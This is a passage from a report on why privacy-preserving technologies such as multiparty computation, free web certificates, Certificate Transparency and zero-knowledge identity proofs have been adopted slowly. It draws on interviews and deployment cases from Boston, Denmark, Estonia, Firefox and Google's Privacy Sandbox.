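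Agrawal, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Design and Governance Challenges in the Development of Privacy-Preserving Computation*, interviewed nine experts in the spring and summer of 2020. All nine had worked on privacy-preserving computation, so they talked more about the problems with building it. One cryptographer called homomorphic encryption "brittle", meaning that a small change in settings can ruin its speed or security. Software libraries that hide these settings from programmers tend to run slowly, while those that expose them require an expert. Clients also kept their data in incompatible custom systems, a problem that no cryptographic protocol fixes. The two policy experts thought the technology was nearly ready to use, but people trying to apply it were more frustrated. One researcher said academic incentives made this worse, because journals and conferences reward faster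 protocols and few cryptographers are interested in usability.

For *Factors affecting the decision to develop MPC for Collective action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ho (2022) approached 12 people connected with financial-crime investigation in the Netherlands. Nine agreed to an interview, but two withdrew after seeing the questions. Of the remaining seven, only one had developed a multiparty computation (MPC) system. The investigators liked the idea of pooling data because they currently see only the records within the scope of a case. But they did not understand MPC well enough to trust it, and they worried that some members would take results without contributing data. Most wanted the government to organise the collaboration, even though they considered the government slow and short of expertise. Ho recruited this very small sample from one industry, mostly through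 personal contacts.

The answers depend heavily on whom the researchers asked. Officials cited the law, engineers cited fragile software, and investigators who had just heard of the technique said they knew too little about it. Each group described the obstacle it faced most directly, so counting mentions would not show which obstacle delays adoption longest.

No newer interview study covers the same ground in as much detail, but *Building Privacy-Preserving Technologies of Societal Impact*, by Blanton and Kamm, reports on a seminar in Germany in summer 2025 where 28 researchers and practitioners compared their experience. Kamm also presented a 2023 Estonian project that interviewed people from 18 state agencies about privacy-preserving technologies. Uptake had remained slow, although the techniques had become faster and easier to use.

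One speaker, Dan Bogdanov of the Estonian company Cybernetica, divided what a successful project needs into easier and harder parts. He counted training people, publishing code and funding pilots among the easier parts, and noted that the EU had invested more than €300 million in privacy technologies and the United States more than $300 million. He also counted regulatory support as easier, which is surprising given the 2012 interviews. The harder parts were persuading a customer to choose the technique, keeping the code working for years, finding money and staff to run the servers, and winning public trust. If Bogdanov is right, the advice to "invest in deployment" is too vague, because funders have already paid for many pilots and the shortage comes after the pilot stage.

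Some researchers give more weight to the technology's own problems. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, attribute the limited use of multiparty computation to the heavy computation it requires and to a lack of guidance on which protocol suits which job. Public trust is also largely unmeasured. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether people who donate data would accept multiparty computation, which involves more organisations and more complicated processing than ordinary encryption.

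### Boston's pay study

The city of Boston and the Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure pay gaps by gender and ethnicity at every level of seniority. More than 100 employers supported the plan, but it stalled over worries about confidentiality. The council had originally enlisted a local university to collect and study the figures. Neither the university nor anyone else would accept liability for a leak, so the usual solution, a third party that everybody trusts with the data, was unavailable.

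Computer scientists at Boston University offered multiparty computation instead. The calculation was hardly more complicated than the payroll example with three employers, but the team spent nearly two years discussing it with executives, personnel managers, lawyers and city officials, often with only a whiteboard or slides to explain it. The team chose one of the simplest protocols over more powerful ones because the people who had to approve the system needed to understand it.

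The same reasoning shaped the software. Employers typed their figures into a web page that looked like a spreadsheet, so they had nothing to install. They could submit at any time and resubmit if they found a mistake. Collecting figures from so many organisations took days, whereas modern systems finish a calculation of this size in seconds or minutes. The team concluded that the human steps took much longer than the computing. A protocol ten times as fast would hardly have changed when the council got its results.

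The council did get them, and published a report on the pay gaps. Some of the two years went into working out what the software should do, so not all of that time was delay. A second city could presumably reuse the design and most of the explanations. The case still supports premise 2 of the thesis for tools of this kind, because the mathematics was decades old and the employers consented last. The technique also mattered, because the employers had already refused to go ahead without it.

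### The Danish auction and Estonia's linked records

Denmark held its sugar-beet auction in January 2008 because the EU had sharply cut its support for sugar beet, and production contracts needed to move to the farmers who could grow it most profitably. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* why neither the farmers nor Danisco, the only processor, could run the auction alone. Danisco might have used the farmers' bids against them when it renegotiated their contracts. The farmers could not leave Danisco out, because it administered the contracts and some of them secured debts that farmers owed it. Hiring a consultancy would have been expensive, and both sides would still have had to agree on its security rules.

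Each of the 1,229 bidders could state how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The bids went in as shares, which three servers added into hidden totals for supply and demand at every price. The servers then compared the two totals at the middle price. If demand was higher than supply, the right price had to be higher, so they discarded the lower half and repeated the test in the middle of what remained. Twelve comparisons are enough for 4,000 prices, since 2¹² is 4,096. The servers could safely publish the result of each comparison because supply rises with the price and demand falls, so anyone who knows the final price can already tell which was larger at any other price.

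The computation ran on three ordinary laptops. *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (Talviste, 2015) puts the running time at about 30 minutes, most of it spent decrypting the shares. Contracts for about 25,000 tons were traded.

When Bogetoft and colleagues surveyed the farmers, 78% of those who answered agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important, and only 3% disagreed. But the team also admits that Danisco and the farmers' association obviously needed a national exchange, and that a cheap electronic one would have appealed to them whether or not it was secure. It was cheap partly because the researchers worked for free, so the saving compared with a consultancy is poor evidence that the technique could cover its own costs. Repeated use is better evidence, as the auction had run successfully a second time before Bogetoft and colleagues published their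 account, and it reportedly continued every year until 2015, when the farmers no longer needed it.

Estonia's project to link tax and education records depended more on the law than on anyone's willingness to pay. Universities suspected that IT students were dropping out or graduating late because companies hired them during their studies, and linking the records could settle the question. The finance ministry's IT centre, the state's information system authority and Cybernetica each ran a server, and an economic research centre received the results. Talviste, who worked at Cybernetica, reports about 16 million tax records and 200,000 education records, but the UN's handbook gives different figures. The owners of the records loaded them at the start of 2015, and the analysis was still under way when Talviste wrote. The project was a single study, with no continuing service to maintain.

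Two of the people UaESMC interviewed in 2012 had predicted the legal difficulty. One said Estonian law had no concept for multiparty computation, and the other doubted that the technique would remove the reasons for forbidding officials to merge state databases. Three years later, the data protection agency's favourable opinion solved the problem for this study.

Other projects can't rely on getting the same answer. At the 2025 seminar, Meiko Jensen of Karlstad University discussed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In Jensen's view, the intermediate results of a multiparty computation may still be linkable to a person, so in most cases organisations should not treat the technique as a way of making data anonymous. Each server operator may also take on its own legal duties, so a project that hopes to avoid privacy law may end up with more parties subject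 to it.

### Where recent projects lost time

An American project tried to avoid most of these difficulties by using no real personal data, but it still spent months waiting for permission. *Secure Multiparty Computation* describes the lessons. It comes from America's DataHub, a public-private partnership that does research for the statistics centre of the US National Science Foundation. The project wanted to analyse financial data together with data from the Department of Veterans Affairs. To save time, the team used synthetic data, which are artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones.

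JPMorgan Chase publicly listed a suitable synthetic dataset, and the team had a helpful contact there, so it expected quick access. But the bank's terms did not allow the team to share the data with the project's other organisations, and the request was still unresolved after about three months. The team eventually obtained a synthetic dataset from a large bank after someone inside the bank took up its case. The team also found that its first financial dataset lacked variables the study needed. The Estonian statistics official had described roughly the same problem in 2012. The researchers needed to know what was in the data before they could write their analysis, but they could not look without a signed agreement.

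Lawyers advised that ten or eleven months was too short to draft a new kind of data agreement for privacy technology and get the institutions to accept it, so the team changed that part of the project. A reorganisation at the Department of Veterans Affairs caused more delay. Using real records would have taken longer still, because it requires a lengthy security authorisation that this project did not attempt.

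The technical work went better. The existing software could handle ordinary database queries but not linear regression, a standard statistical method the study required. The team included the software's main maintainer, who helped build the missing part quickly. AI tools also sped up development considerably by drafting some of the specialised code, which the team's cryptographers then had to correct. In terms of the timing model, AI shortened a stage that was not going to finish last. The team hopes later AI tools will also clean and match the data, a slow job that each data owner currently has to do before the secure computation can begin.

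Some of the lost time was avoidable. The Department of Veterans Affairs responded faster than the bank because the team had written a one-page summary, in the department's own vocabulary, of what veterans would gain. The project also paid for an affiliated research institute to take part, which gave the request an internal sponsor. America's DataHub now advises projects to involve legal departments from the start and to allow four to six months for obtaining commercial data. This modestly supports premise 4, that money and effort can get institutions to act sooner.

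A survey of art-museum staff in the United States is the main counterexample to Boston's finding about computing time. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Ugly*, Kaptchuk, Benoit-Bryan and colleagues describe how an organisation of museum professionals used multiparty computation to ask sensitive questions about working conditions. The organisation ran one server and Boston University ran the other, over a consumer-grade internet connection. The analysis required so much filtering and comparing over that connection that single runs took 15 to 30 hours, and frequent crashes meant some computations lasted up to a week. The analysts also thought of new questions after each result, and every new question required more programming and another run.

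Better software would clearly have helped them, but people still caused more of the delay. The museum organisation and the cryptographers first talked in the autumn of 2021, and a year later they had still not specified which calculations they wanted. Near the end, the museum organisation proposed publishing the raw data as an appendix, as social scientists often do. The cryptographers thought this would defeat the purpose of using multiparty computation. Kaptchuk and colleagues found that the technique gave the two sides no vocabulary for discussing how much a result would reveal. DataHub's team expects a similar difficulty with banks and credit bureaus. A company that insists on hiding its inputs will probably also want noise added to the published results.

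The published cases are biased because the people who built the systems wrote most of the accounts, and they wrote about projects that had got far enough to be worth describing. Participants in the 2025 seminar spoke of a "PET graveyard" (PET stands for privacy-enhancing technology) of pilots that ended when their research funding ran out. The cases are good evidence of where time went in projects that produced something, but much weaker evidence of why other organisations never started or why so many pilots had no successor.

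### A deployment running in 2026

Some systems have become routine. Rotterdam uses multiparty computation to see whether its policies on developmental delay in toddlers are working. According to Roseman Labs, which supplies the system, the city now gets feedback after one month instead of a year and a half.

The Firefox web browser is a much larger example. Its maker, Mozilla, wants to know how well the browser performs, but its own rules bar it from collecting anything that could reveal which websites a person visits. Each browser therefore splits its measurements into shares and sends them to two servers run by different organisations. The servers use zero-knowledge proofs to reject malformed entries before adding up the rest. Jones and Geoghegan (2026) report in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* that the service behind this, Divvi Up, has been running for more than three years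 and has processed over 4.5 billion reports from Firefox and other applications, including more than 450 million in a single week.

Jones and Geoghegan name three obstacles that kept earlier systems out of regular use. One was speed, which Divvi Up addresses by offering only sums, counts, histograms and similar statistics. A user's device prepares the shares in less than a millisecond. Earlier systems also needed a cryptographer on every project, but a set of approved configurations now largely removes that need. They say the hardest obstacle was finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server. The Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit behind Divvi Up, runs it as a service.

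This ranking favours what Divvi Up sells, but the biomedical researcher in Estonia, who had no service to promote, raised the same problem 14 years earlier. Divvi Up also benefited from an earlier large project that gained its first users through a public emergency, as few other projects have. According to Divvi Up's *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, its engineers drew on their experience with the statistics system for exposure notifications, the phone alerts that warned people about contact with COVID-19 cases.

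The Firefox deployment was also easier than most coordination problems because Mozilla could make one decision for its browser and needed only one partner to run the other server. The Boston council had to persuade more than 100 employers, each with its own lawyers. The billions of reports are evidence that the technique works at scale, but they don't show that rivals have become more willing to use it with each other.

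### Barriers or weak demand?

Uptake may instead be slow because most organisations don't need secure computation very much. A contract or a trusted third party may already be good enough for them. If so, neither removing barriers nor improving AI would increase uptake much. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to look at groups that have got past the barriers, which should keep using the tool if the barriers were the problem and lose interest if demand was weak.

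In 2010 the Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications decided to collect figures such as profits, labour costs and exports from its members, so that they could compare themselves with the rest of the industry. Because the figures were confidential, the association chose to process them with multiparty computation. Members logged in to the association's website with their usual passwords and filled in a form, and three member companies hosted the servers. The association used the system twice in 2011. Talviste writes that its board then no longer felt a need for the extra privacy and switched to a more open way of collecting the data. The software and hosts were already in place and the users worked in technology, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the switch.

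The association was short of resources, so the same person administered all three servers and could have put the shares back together. This made the test imperfect, because members got weaker protection than the design promised and might have valued the full version more. Still, Talviste gives no sign that this was the reason for dropping the system.

The other cases can be sorted by whether the people involved had an acceptable alternative.

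| Case | Alternative to secure computation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool Spot | The exchange itself, which clients trusted | No need for the technique |
| Estonian IT companies | More open data collection by their association | Used twice, then dropped |
| A hospital that DataHub's team approached | Matching records by their hashes | Preferred the hashes |
| Danish beet farmers | A consultancy, at a high price | Used, and then used again |
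| Boston employers | None, since nobody would accept the liability | Used, and the council published its report |
| Firefox | None that Mozilla's rules allowed | Still in use in July 2026 |

People generally put up with the trouble of using secure computation only when they had no easier alternative. Six cases chosen after the outcome was known cannot establish a rule, but weak demand explains the first two rows better than any barrier does. The hospital is harder to classify. According to America's DataHub, it preferred hashing because it had seen a city-wide study use that method, which looks more like a lack of familiar examples than a lack of need. Interviewees in 2012 and seminar participants in 2025 also said that potential users want to see success stories first. Funders can help by supporting visible deployments, since each one makes it easier to persuade the next users.

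Privacy law also creates less demand for multiparty computation than enthusiasts might expect. As Jensen pointed out at the seminar, the GDPR does not require it, and weaker tools may be enough to comply. An organisation that only wants to satisfy its regulator has little reason to take on the extra work. Some of the hospitals seminar participants had dealt with saw no point in going beyond the legal minimum, and many were already struggling with their existing IT.

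Weak demand can't be the whole explanation, because interviewees also described needs that had no satisfactory solution. Retailers wanted to compare their visitor numbers, but none would share its own. A banking specialist saw value in comparing fraud losses between banks across Europe. The biomedical researcher had to carry patients' identities from one database to another to link their records, although the final statistics did not require names. But people can express interest in an interview without committing to anything, and the Estonian IT companies were also interested before they tried the technology.

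Where both sides would accept a trusted third party, a funder who pays for secure computation will probably get another abandoned pilot. Premise 4 of the thesis fails in this case because setting standards doesn't create a need. Where neither side will let anyone hold the data, as in Boston, funding deployment is much more likely to lead to use. Rival governments often have no third party that both would trust with their secrets, so in this respect they are closer to the Boston employers than to Nord Pool's clients.

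A tool can be valuable to society even if it lacks paying customers. Boston's pay study had the same funding problem as confidential monitoring, because much of the benefit of measuring pay gaps goes to employees and the public rather than to the employers who supply the data. Participants in the 2025 seminar suggested that governments fund such software as basic infrastructure, like water or electricity, including the cost of running it after the pilot ends.

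## Before-and-after cases: what happened when price, standards or rules changed

The interviews and project reports record what people think held them up. A better test is to see what happens when somebody removes an obstacle but leaves the cryptography much as it was. This has happened several times on the web, and better AI played no part. None of these cases is a clean experiment, because other things changed at the same time. A few browser makers can also set terms for almost every website, a power nobody had over the employers in Boston's pay study.

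### Free certificates and web encryption

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, dates from the mid-1990s. To offer it, a website needs a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a cryptographic key belongs to that web address. In mid-2015 a certificate for a single address cost an average of $178 a year from the five largest authorities that charged for them, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues in *Let's Encrypt*. Installing a certificate often took over an hour, and operators let about a fifth of certificates lapse. The encryption itself hardly slowed a typical site.

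Let's Encrypt removed both the price and the manual work of getting a website certificate. This free certificate authority, run by the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind Divvi Up, opened to the public on 3 December 2015. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the address (for instance by placing a file there for the authority to look up) and installs the result. Certificates last 90 days, and the program renews them before they expire. Another authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011. Aas and colleagues, who built Let's Encrypt, argue that being free and being automatic depend on each other, because an authority can't give away millions of certificates if its staff have to check each one, and automatic renewal is much less useful if it fails whenever a credit card expires.

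Estimates of what followed differ by browser and by what they count. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. ISRG (2025), using Firefox data, reports a worldwide rise from below 30% to around 80% in about five years. The security blogger Helme read Firefox's figures as showing that HTTPS grew by one percentage point every four months before the launch and one point a month afterwards. At the earlier rate, HTTPS would have gained about 15 points in five years, compared with the roughly 50 that ISRG reports.

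Let's Encrypt doesn't account for the whole difference. In 2013 the public learned how widely the US National Security Agency monitored internet traffic, which set off what *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and Moura, 2016) calls an "encryption rush". *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) lists several other pressures. Google's search engine slightly favoured encrypted sites, the White House required HTTPS on federal ones, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type a password into an unencrypted page. These warnings may have sustained the growth, but they came too late to have started it, because HTTPS's share of desktop browsing had already risen by more than ten percentage points in 2016.

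By 2019 Let's Encrypt had more certificates in force than all other authorities combined, but its free certificates protected only 3.6% of the full connections that users of Firefox's test version made. Most browsing goes to large sites, which mostly got their certificates elsewhere. Among sites with HTTPS, 5% of the thousand most popular used Let's Encrypt, compared with 35% of the top million. The large authorities' list prices had not fallen by then, so Let's Encrypt did not spread encryption by forcing its competitors to charge less. Price and labour seem to have held back small sites in particular, while large ones responded to news about surveillance, search rankings and browsers.

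Many owners of the small sites never chose to encrypt them. Around 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some turned on encryption for every customer.

The case supports premise 4 of the bottleneck thesis, that money and effort can help institutions develop sooner. ISRG spent a modest amount, about $3 million in 2018. It also needed help from IdenTrust, an established authority that vouched for it so that existing browsers would accept its certificates from the first day.

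Growth in HTTPS use has largely stopped since 2020. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits and found that many had given no attention to switching, although it was not especially hard. Google therefore planned for Chrome to ask users' permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS, starting in October 2026. Making a tool free and easy to use is evidently not enough to get organisations to adopt it when they have no reason to think about it.

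### Certificate Transparency

In 2011 a certificate authority that browsers trusted wrongly issued a certificate for Google's web addresses, and attackers used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Certificate Transparency makes such certificates easier to discover. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. The log links its entries with hashes, so outsiders can detect whether the operator later deletes or alters one. This is a commitment like the sealed bids, except that everyone can see the contents.

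The Certificate Transparency specification appeared in 2013, but hardly anyone followed it at first. According to *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018), the logs initially held few certificates, mainly from Google and GoDaddy, and certificate authorities had privacy, business and security reasons not to publish theirs.

In September 2013 Google announced its first requirement, which applied to "extended validation" certificates, the kind that involve extra identity checks. If a site had one, Chrome displayed the company's legal name beside the web address. From the start of 2015, it would do so only if the certificate was in the logs. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues found in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that most authorities began to include proof of logging in these certificates only in the month before the deadline. The standard had been available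 all along, so the deadline explains the timing much better.

In 2016 Google extended the requirement to new certificates from Symantec, an authority that had issued improper ones. In late July 2018 Google extended it to every certificate issued after April of that year. By early September 2018 the rules applied to 42.6% of Chrome's encrypted connections, and 99.5% of those complied.

But much of the growth came before the general rule. In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of encrypted connections already met Chrome's policy, although existing rules covered only 15%. Some authorities were preparing for the summer. Others had acted voluntarily, above all Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages on behalf of other sites and logs every certificate it serves. Among the compliant sites in the 10,000 most popular, about 42% had a certificate from Cloudflare. So the usual account, in which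 browsers forced everyone to comply, leaves out a large company that wanted the system to succeed. (Stark and most of the other researchers worked at Google, and one worked at Cloudflare, but their counts do not flatter the mandate.)

Logging also spread easily because few organisations had to do any work. The certificate authority can put the log's promise inside the certificate, so the website's owner doesn't need to know that logs exist.

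Enforcing such a rule is risky. When Chrome blocked a site for missing log records in September 2018, users clicked through the warning 49% of the time, compared with 28% for certificate warnings in general. Some wrote on Google's help forum that they had switched to another browser. Chrome was popular enough to survive this, but a smaller browser that went first might have lost its users without changing anything.

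### Identity proofs in the EU's digital wallet

For the EU's digital identity wallet, new mathematics removed a barrier that policy would have taken years to shift, whereas with web encryption and the logs, people changed the conditions around a technique that already worked. The wallet is a phone app for storing documents such as an identity card, driving licence or education record and proving facts from them. Each member state must offer at least one, and use is voluntary, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA).

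Suppose someone uses the wallet to prove their age in a bar and then in a pharmacy. The wallet can hide their name and birth date, but it has to show the government's signature, a long number unique to that document. If the bar and the pharmacy compare records, they can tell that they served the same person.

Cryptographers had developed a remedy, anonymous credentials, long before the wallet. In schemes such as BBS+, the issuer uses a special kind of signature, and the holder proves in zero knowledge that they have one, without showing it. But to stop people from copying a credential to somebody else's device, the phone's security chip has to sign a fresh challenge each time the credential is used, and these chips generally support ECDSA, an older and widely used signature method. BBS+ would require changes to the secure chip and operating system of every device, according to the trade publication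 Biometric Update. BBS+ was also missing from the lists of approved algorithms that governments use to certify security products.

The EU's designers kept ECDSA and chose a workaround called batch issuance. The government, as issuer, gives each wallet a stack of single-use credentials, all with different keys and signatures, and the wallet uses a new one each time. The bar and the pharmacy then see unrelated numbers. But the issuer knows which numbers it gave to whom, so with a shop's help it could still trace a person. The cryptographer Lehmann argues that the design therefore fails the unlinkability requirement in EU law. According to slides from HPI, a German research institute, batch issuance is also laborious, because issuers have to manage all the batches and wallets have to create and manage large numbers of keys.

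In late 2024 two Google researchers, Matteo Frigo and Abhi Shelat, published a way round the problem, now called Longfellow. It changes the proof but keeps the ECDSA signatures that the issuer puts on the document and the phone's chip puts on the challenge. The phone proves, without showing either signature, that the issuer's signature is valid, that the document gives an age above the limit, and that the chip's signature matches the device key named in the document. The bar sees only the proof, which is different every time, so even the issuer can't recognise it.

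Nobody had made this practical before because ECDSA and the hash function SHA-256 are awkward to handle inside a proof. Many fast proof systems rely on an arithmetical shortcut that does not work directly with the numbers ECDSA uses on phones. Frigo and Shelat avoided this problem by combining two existing proof techniques, and cut the time for a complete proof about a mobile driving licence to about 1.2 seconds on a phone. Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat say the method works with credentials governments have already issued. Hyperledger, an open-source software project, has published a proposal with the same aim, which also needs no change to hardware, firmware or operating systems.

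In the timing model, this removes the hardware date rather than just bringing it forward, because people already carry the necessary chips. The thesis treats technique as finished and deployment as the remaining work, but here a better technique made deployment much easier. Frigo and Shelat's advance was human mathematics, not an AI capability. But if AI can find similar workarounds for other tools, premise 3 (that better AI does not bring the hardware or the institutions forward) will be hard to maintain.

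The chip problem has been solved, but most countries are still working on the basic wallet app. Google has built the proofs into Google Wallet, and its *Opening up 'Zero-Knowledge Proof' technology to promote privacy in age assurance* offers the code to member states. ISRG has written a second implementation, which a partner foundation plans to put into an EU wallet called wwWallet. The deadline for the wallets is 24 December 2026, and in September Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 members would miss it. *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reported that Romania launched its wallet that month. Germany plans to start on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners, according to *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'* (Liang, 2026).

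The reasons for the delay are mostly institutional. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official says that practically no country will be on time. The European Commission is still developing the certification requirements, and Latvia is still working on its regulations and procurement. Biometric Update reported on an earlier testing event in which fewer than a quarter of member states took part with working wallets. The organisers said that businesses were ready to accept wallets but needed clear standards and a predictable way to join. So few wallets are in use that there are no adoption figures yet to compare with the years before Longfellow.

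### Google's retreat from the Privacy Sandbox

Advertisers track people with third-party cookies, small files that a company stores in the browser on one site and reads on others. In 2019 Google announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of browser functions that would let companies target and measure advertising without such tracking. Google planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome once the replacements were ready. It had the most popular browser, a cloud business, a large advertising business and plenty of engineers, so a lack of money or skill can hardly explain what happened next.

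Some of the replacements used the techniques this report covers. Attribution Reporting connected ads with later purchases, and Private Aggregation produced more general statistics. For both, browsers could send encrypted reports. An advertising company could total these only inside a trusted execution environment in the cloud, which added random noise to the result. Google also designed trusted-hardware servers for Protected Audience, which ran ad auctions based on sites a person had visited. Others needed no special hardware. With Topics, for example, the browser worked out a few of a person's broad interests and shared them with advertisers.

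Google never removed third-party cookies from Chrome. Britain's competition regulator objected that Google's plans were anticompetitive. Google postponed the removal year after year until July 2024, when it said that Chrome would keep the cookies after all (Fortune, 2024). On 17 October 2025 Google retired most of the Privacy Sandbox, including the three parts that could use trusted hardware. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) gives two reasons: what companies had told Google about the expected value of these functions, and "their low levels of adoption".

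Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, measured adoption of the Sandbox every week from June 2025 to January 2026. Their software visited the 10,000 most popular websites, accepted cookies where a site asked, and recorded which Sandbox functions ran. Protected Audience fell from about 8% of sites to almost none by early August, two months before Google announced its retirement. In January, Attribution Reporting still ran on about 21% of sites and Topics on about 17%, while Private Aggregation was practically absent. By early 2026, 265 organisations had enrolled with Google to use the restricted functions, but only 41 were calling any part of the Sandbox.

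These measurements began almost a year after Google had decided to keep cookies, so they can't show how much that decision mattered. Earlier studies had found Topics on 30–40% of sites during test phases and Protected Audience on as many as 25%. Companies apparently tried these replacements while they expected to need them, and lost interest when cookies stayed available. But the studies used different methods, and a test phase would produce a temporary peak whatever Google decided.

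A comparison with Firefox is more convincing. Since 2021 Firefox has by default kept a separate set of cookies for each site, so that a company can't use them to connect visits to different sites. Chrome supports the same protection, called partitioned cookies, but leaves the choice to the company that sets the cookie. Grib and colleagues visited the same kinds of sites with both browsers. In Chrome, outside companies set ordinary cookies on about 70% of sites and partitioned ones on about 40%. In Firefox, nearly all the cookies were partitioned, because the default applied without advertisers having to agree to it.

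Google could not easily do the same. Its control of Chrome had been enough to impose Certificate Transparency, which took certificate authorities some effort but did not threaten their business. Removing cookies would have hurt Google's competitors in advertising, so a regulator intervened. With no rule requiring companies to use it, the Privacy Sandbox had to attract them on its merits, but it gave them less data and required more engineering. Anthony Katsur, head of the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, said advertisers were widely uninterested, according to EMARKETER's *Marketers relieved to see Google ditch Privacy Sandbox*.

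There are other explanations for the failure. Researchers had shown that companies could combine Topics data over time to re-identify people, and that Protected Audience leaked information, so the privacy benefit was in doubt. Google also redesigned the functions repeatedly, which made building on them risky. The case provides little evidence about trusted hardware, because Grib and colleagues observed browsers and not the cloud servers where the totals were computed.

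Still, the case is awkward for the bottleneck thesis. The obstacles were institutional, as the thesis predicts, but years of investment in deployment by one of the world's richest companies did not overcome them. As with the Estonian IT companies, the intended users already had something that worked. Grib and colleagues conjecture that only regulation could cause a major shift. Partitioned cookies, the one part that spread, were simple, worked in all major browsers and could be used alongside the old cookies. Throughout the study, about half of the sites used them.

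### Do standards cause adoption?

Advocates of secure computation often ask for standards first. The MPC Alliance, a trade association of more than 50 organisations that work on multiparty computation, called them a "prerequisite" for adoption in health care, finance and identity. *Industry Adoption and Standardization Efforts by the MPC Alliance and its Members* (Lapets, 2023) also describes the alliance's survey of 28 guidance documents from 20 organisations, including the UN and NIST. Each document did at most two of three things: cover the field broadly, give good advice on choosing a method, and describe real deployments. Few included much about the technique's costs or legal treatment, which a buyer would want to know.

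ISO and IEC have since published formal standards, in 2023 and 2024, and NIST is now calling for reference designs. But these efforts came long after the first uses. The Danish beet auction was already running 15 years before ISO and IEC agreed on the vocabulary. The other technologies in this section followed a similar pattern.

| Technology | Standard | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt's protocol for automatic certificates | 2019 | 538 million certificates issued by January 2019 |
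| DANE, an alternative way to authenticate websites | 2012 | Almost none by 2019 |
| Certificate Transparency | 2013 | Few certificates until Chrome's rule of 2015 |
| Longfellow | Still a draft | Already in Google Wallet |
| Multiparty computation based on secret sharing | 2024 | Danish auction in 2008, Estonian tax study in 2015 |

DANE, the most instructive case in the table, would have let a website publish its key through the internet's address system instead of using a conventional certificate. Aas and colleagues explain that website operators and browser makers each had no reason to adopt it until the other did. Publishing a standard did not break this deadlock. Let's Encrypt avoided it by issuing certificates that every browser already accepted.

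Standards still matter. Longfellow works on ordinary phones because chip makers and governments had settled on ECDSA years earlier, and that same choice kept BBS+ from being adopted. Once a standard is built into hardware or certification rules, it determines which later tools are easy to deploy. Missing standards can also block a product that a law requires, as with the EU wallets, because countries can't certify an app against requirements that the Commission has not finished.

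Standards therefore seem to matter most when somebody already must or wants to use the tool and is waiting for an approved version. They do much less to make people want it. Writing them too early is also a problem. Lapets compares multiparty computation with databases, whose common features and interfaces took decades to settle, and asks how anyone can standardise the packaging before knowing what it will look like. He also notes that organisations which compute together need contracts and service agreements between several parties, and that nothing comparable existed in 2023. A model contract could be written before cryptographers agree on a protocol.

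## Laboratory tests of speed and security

The techniques for sealed bids and payroll totals are nearly finished, as the bottleneck thesis assumes. An AI auditor that reads a rival's secret files is much more demanding, because its operator must run a large model without seeing the data, or prove afterwards which model ran. Researchers have recently measured how much these methods slow the model down, and have found that the fastest, trusted hardware, is surprisingly easy for a dishonest owner to defeat.

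### Sums, comparisons and network traffic

Adding secret numbers takes little computation. In the payroll example, each employer uploaded three shares instead of the one figure an ordinary survey would need, and three servers each did the additions that one could have done. This roughly triples the work, but each addition takes only about a billionth of a second. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* that servers can add secret shares without sending each other messages. Counts, averages and histograms consist mostly of sums, which is why Divvi Up can process hundreds of millions of reports in a week.

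Multiplications require the servers to exchange messages, and the delays add up when each multiplication depends on the one before. If a round trip between continents takes 100 milliseconds, a chain of 1,000 such multiplications would keep the servers waiting for 100 seconds. On the ordinary local connection that Liu and colleagues measured, with a round trip of about 0.8 milliseconds, they would wait about 0.8 seconds. On the fastest equipment in the same test, a message took about a millionth of a second each way, so the wait would be about two thousandths of a second. Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share a round trip, so the length of the longest chain affects the wait more than the total number of multiplications.

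Garbled circuits, another form of multiparty computation, avoid most of the waiting but send far more data. They break a calculation into elementary logical steps and encrypt each one. Every AND step requires 32 bytes of traffic. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers, which occupy four bytes each, takes about 1,000 AND steps and so about 32,000 bytes of traffic. Liu and colleagues' test task was to multiply a 1,024-by-1,024 table of secret numbers by a list of 1,024, which takes about a million multiplications, or more than 30 gigabytes of traffic.

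Faster networks helped only after the researchers rewrote the software. Replacing a 10-gigabit network card with a 200-gigabit one made little difference to garbled circuits, because the programs were too slow to use the extra capacity. After the redesign, garbled circuits ran about 4.5 times as fast as at the start, and secret sharing about 10 times as fast. Liu and colleagues estimate that moving from the public internet to a well-designed local network could improve performance by up to 1,000 times, though they call this estimate optimistic.

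Most projects can't use such a network yet, because their servers are supposed to belong to organisations that don't trust each other and so usually sit in different clouds or regions. Liu and colleagues suggest putting the servers in separate data centres on the same city block, joined by a 150-metre cable that costs about $500. Two governments that distrust each other might need buildings on either side of a shared border. The researchers knew of no cloud companies that offered this arrangement, so the speed-up depends on deployment, as we would expect if the thesis is right.

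### Running a language model on hidden data

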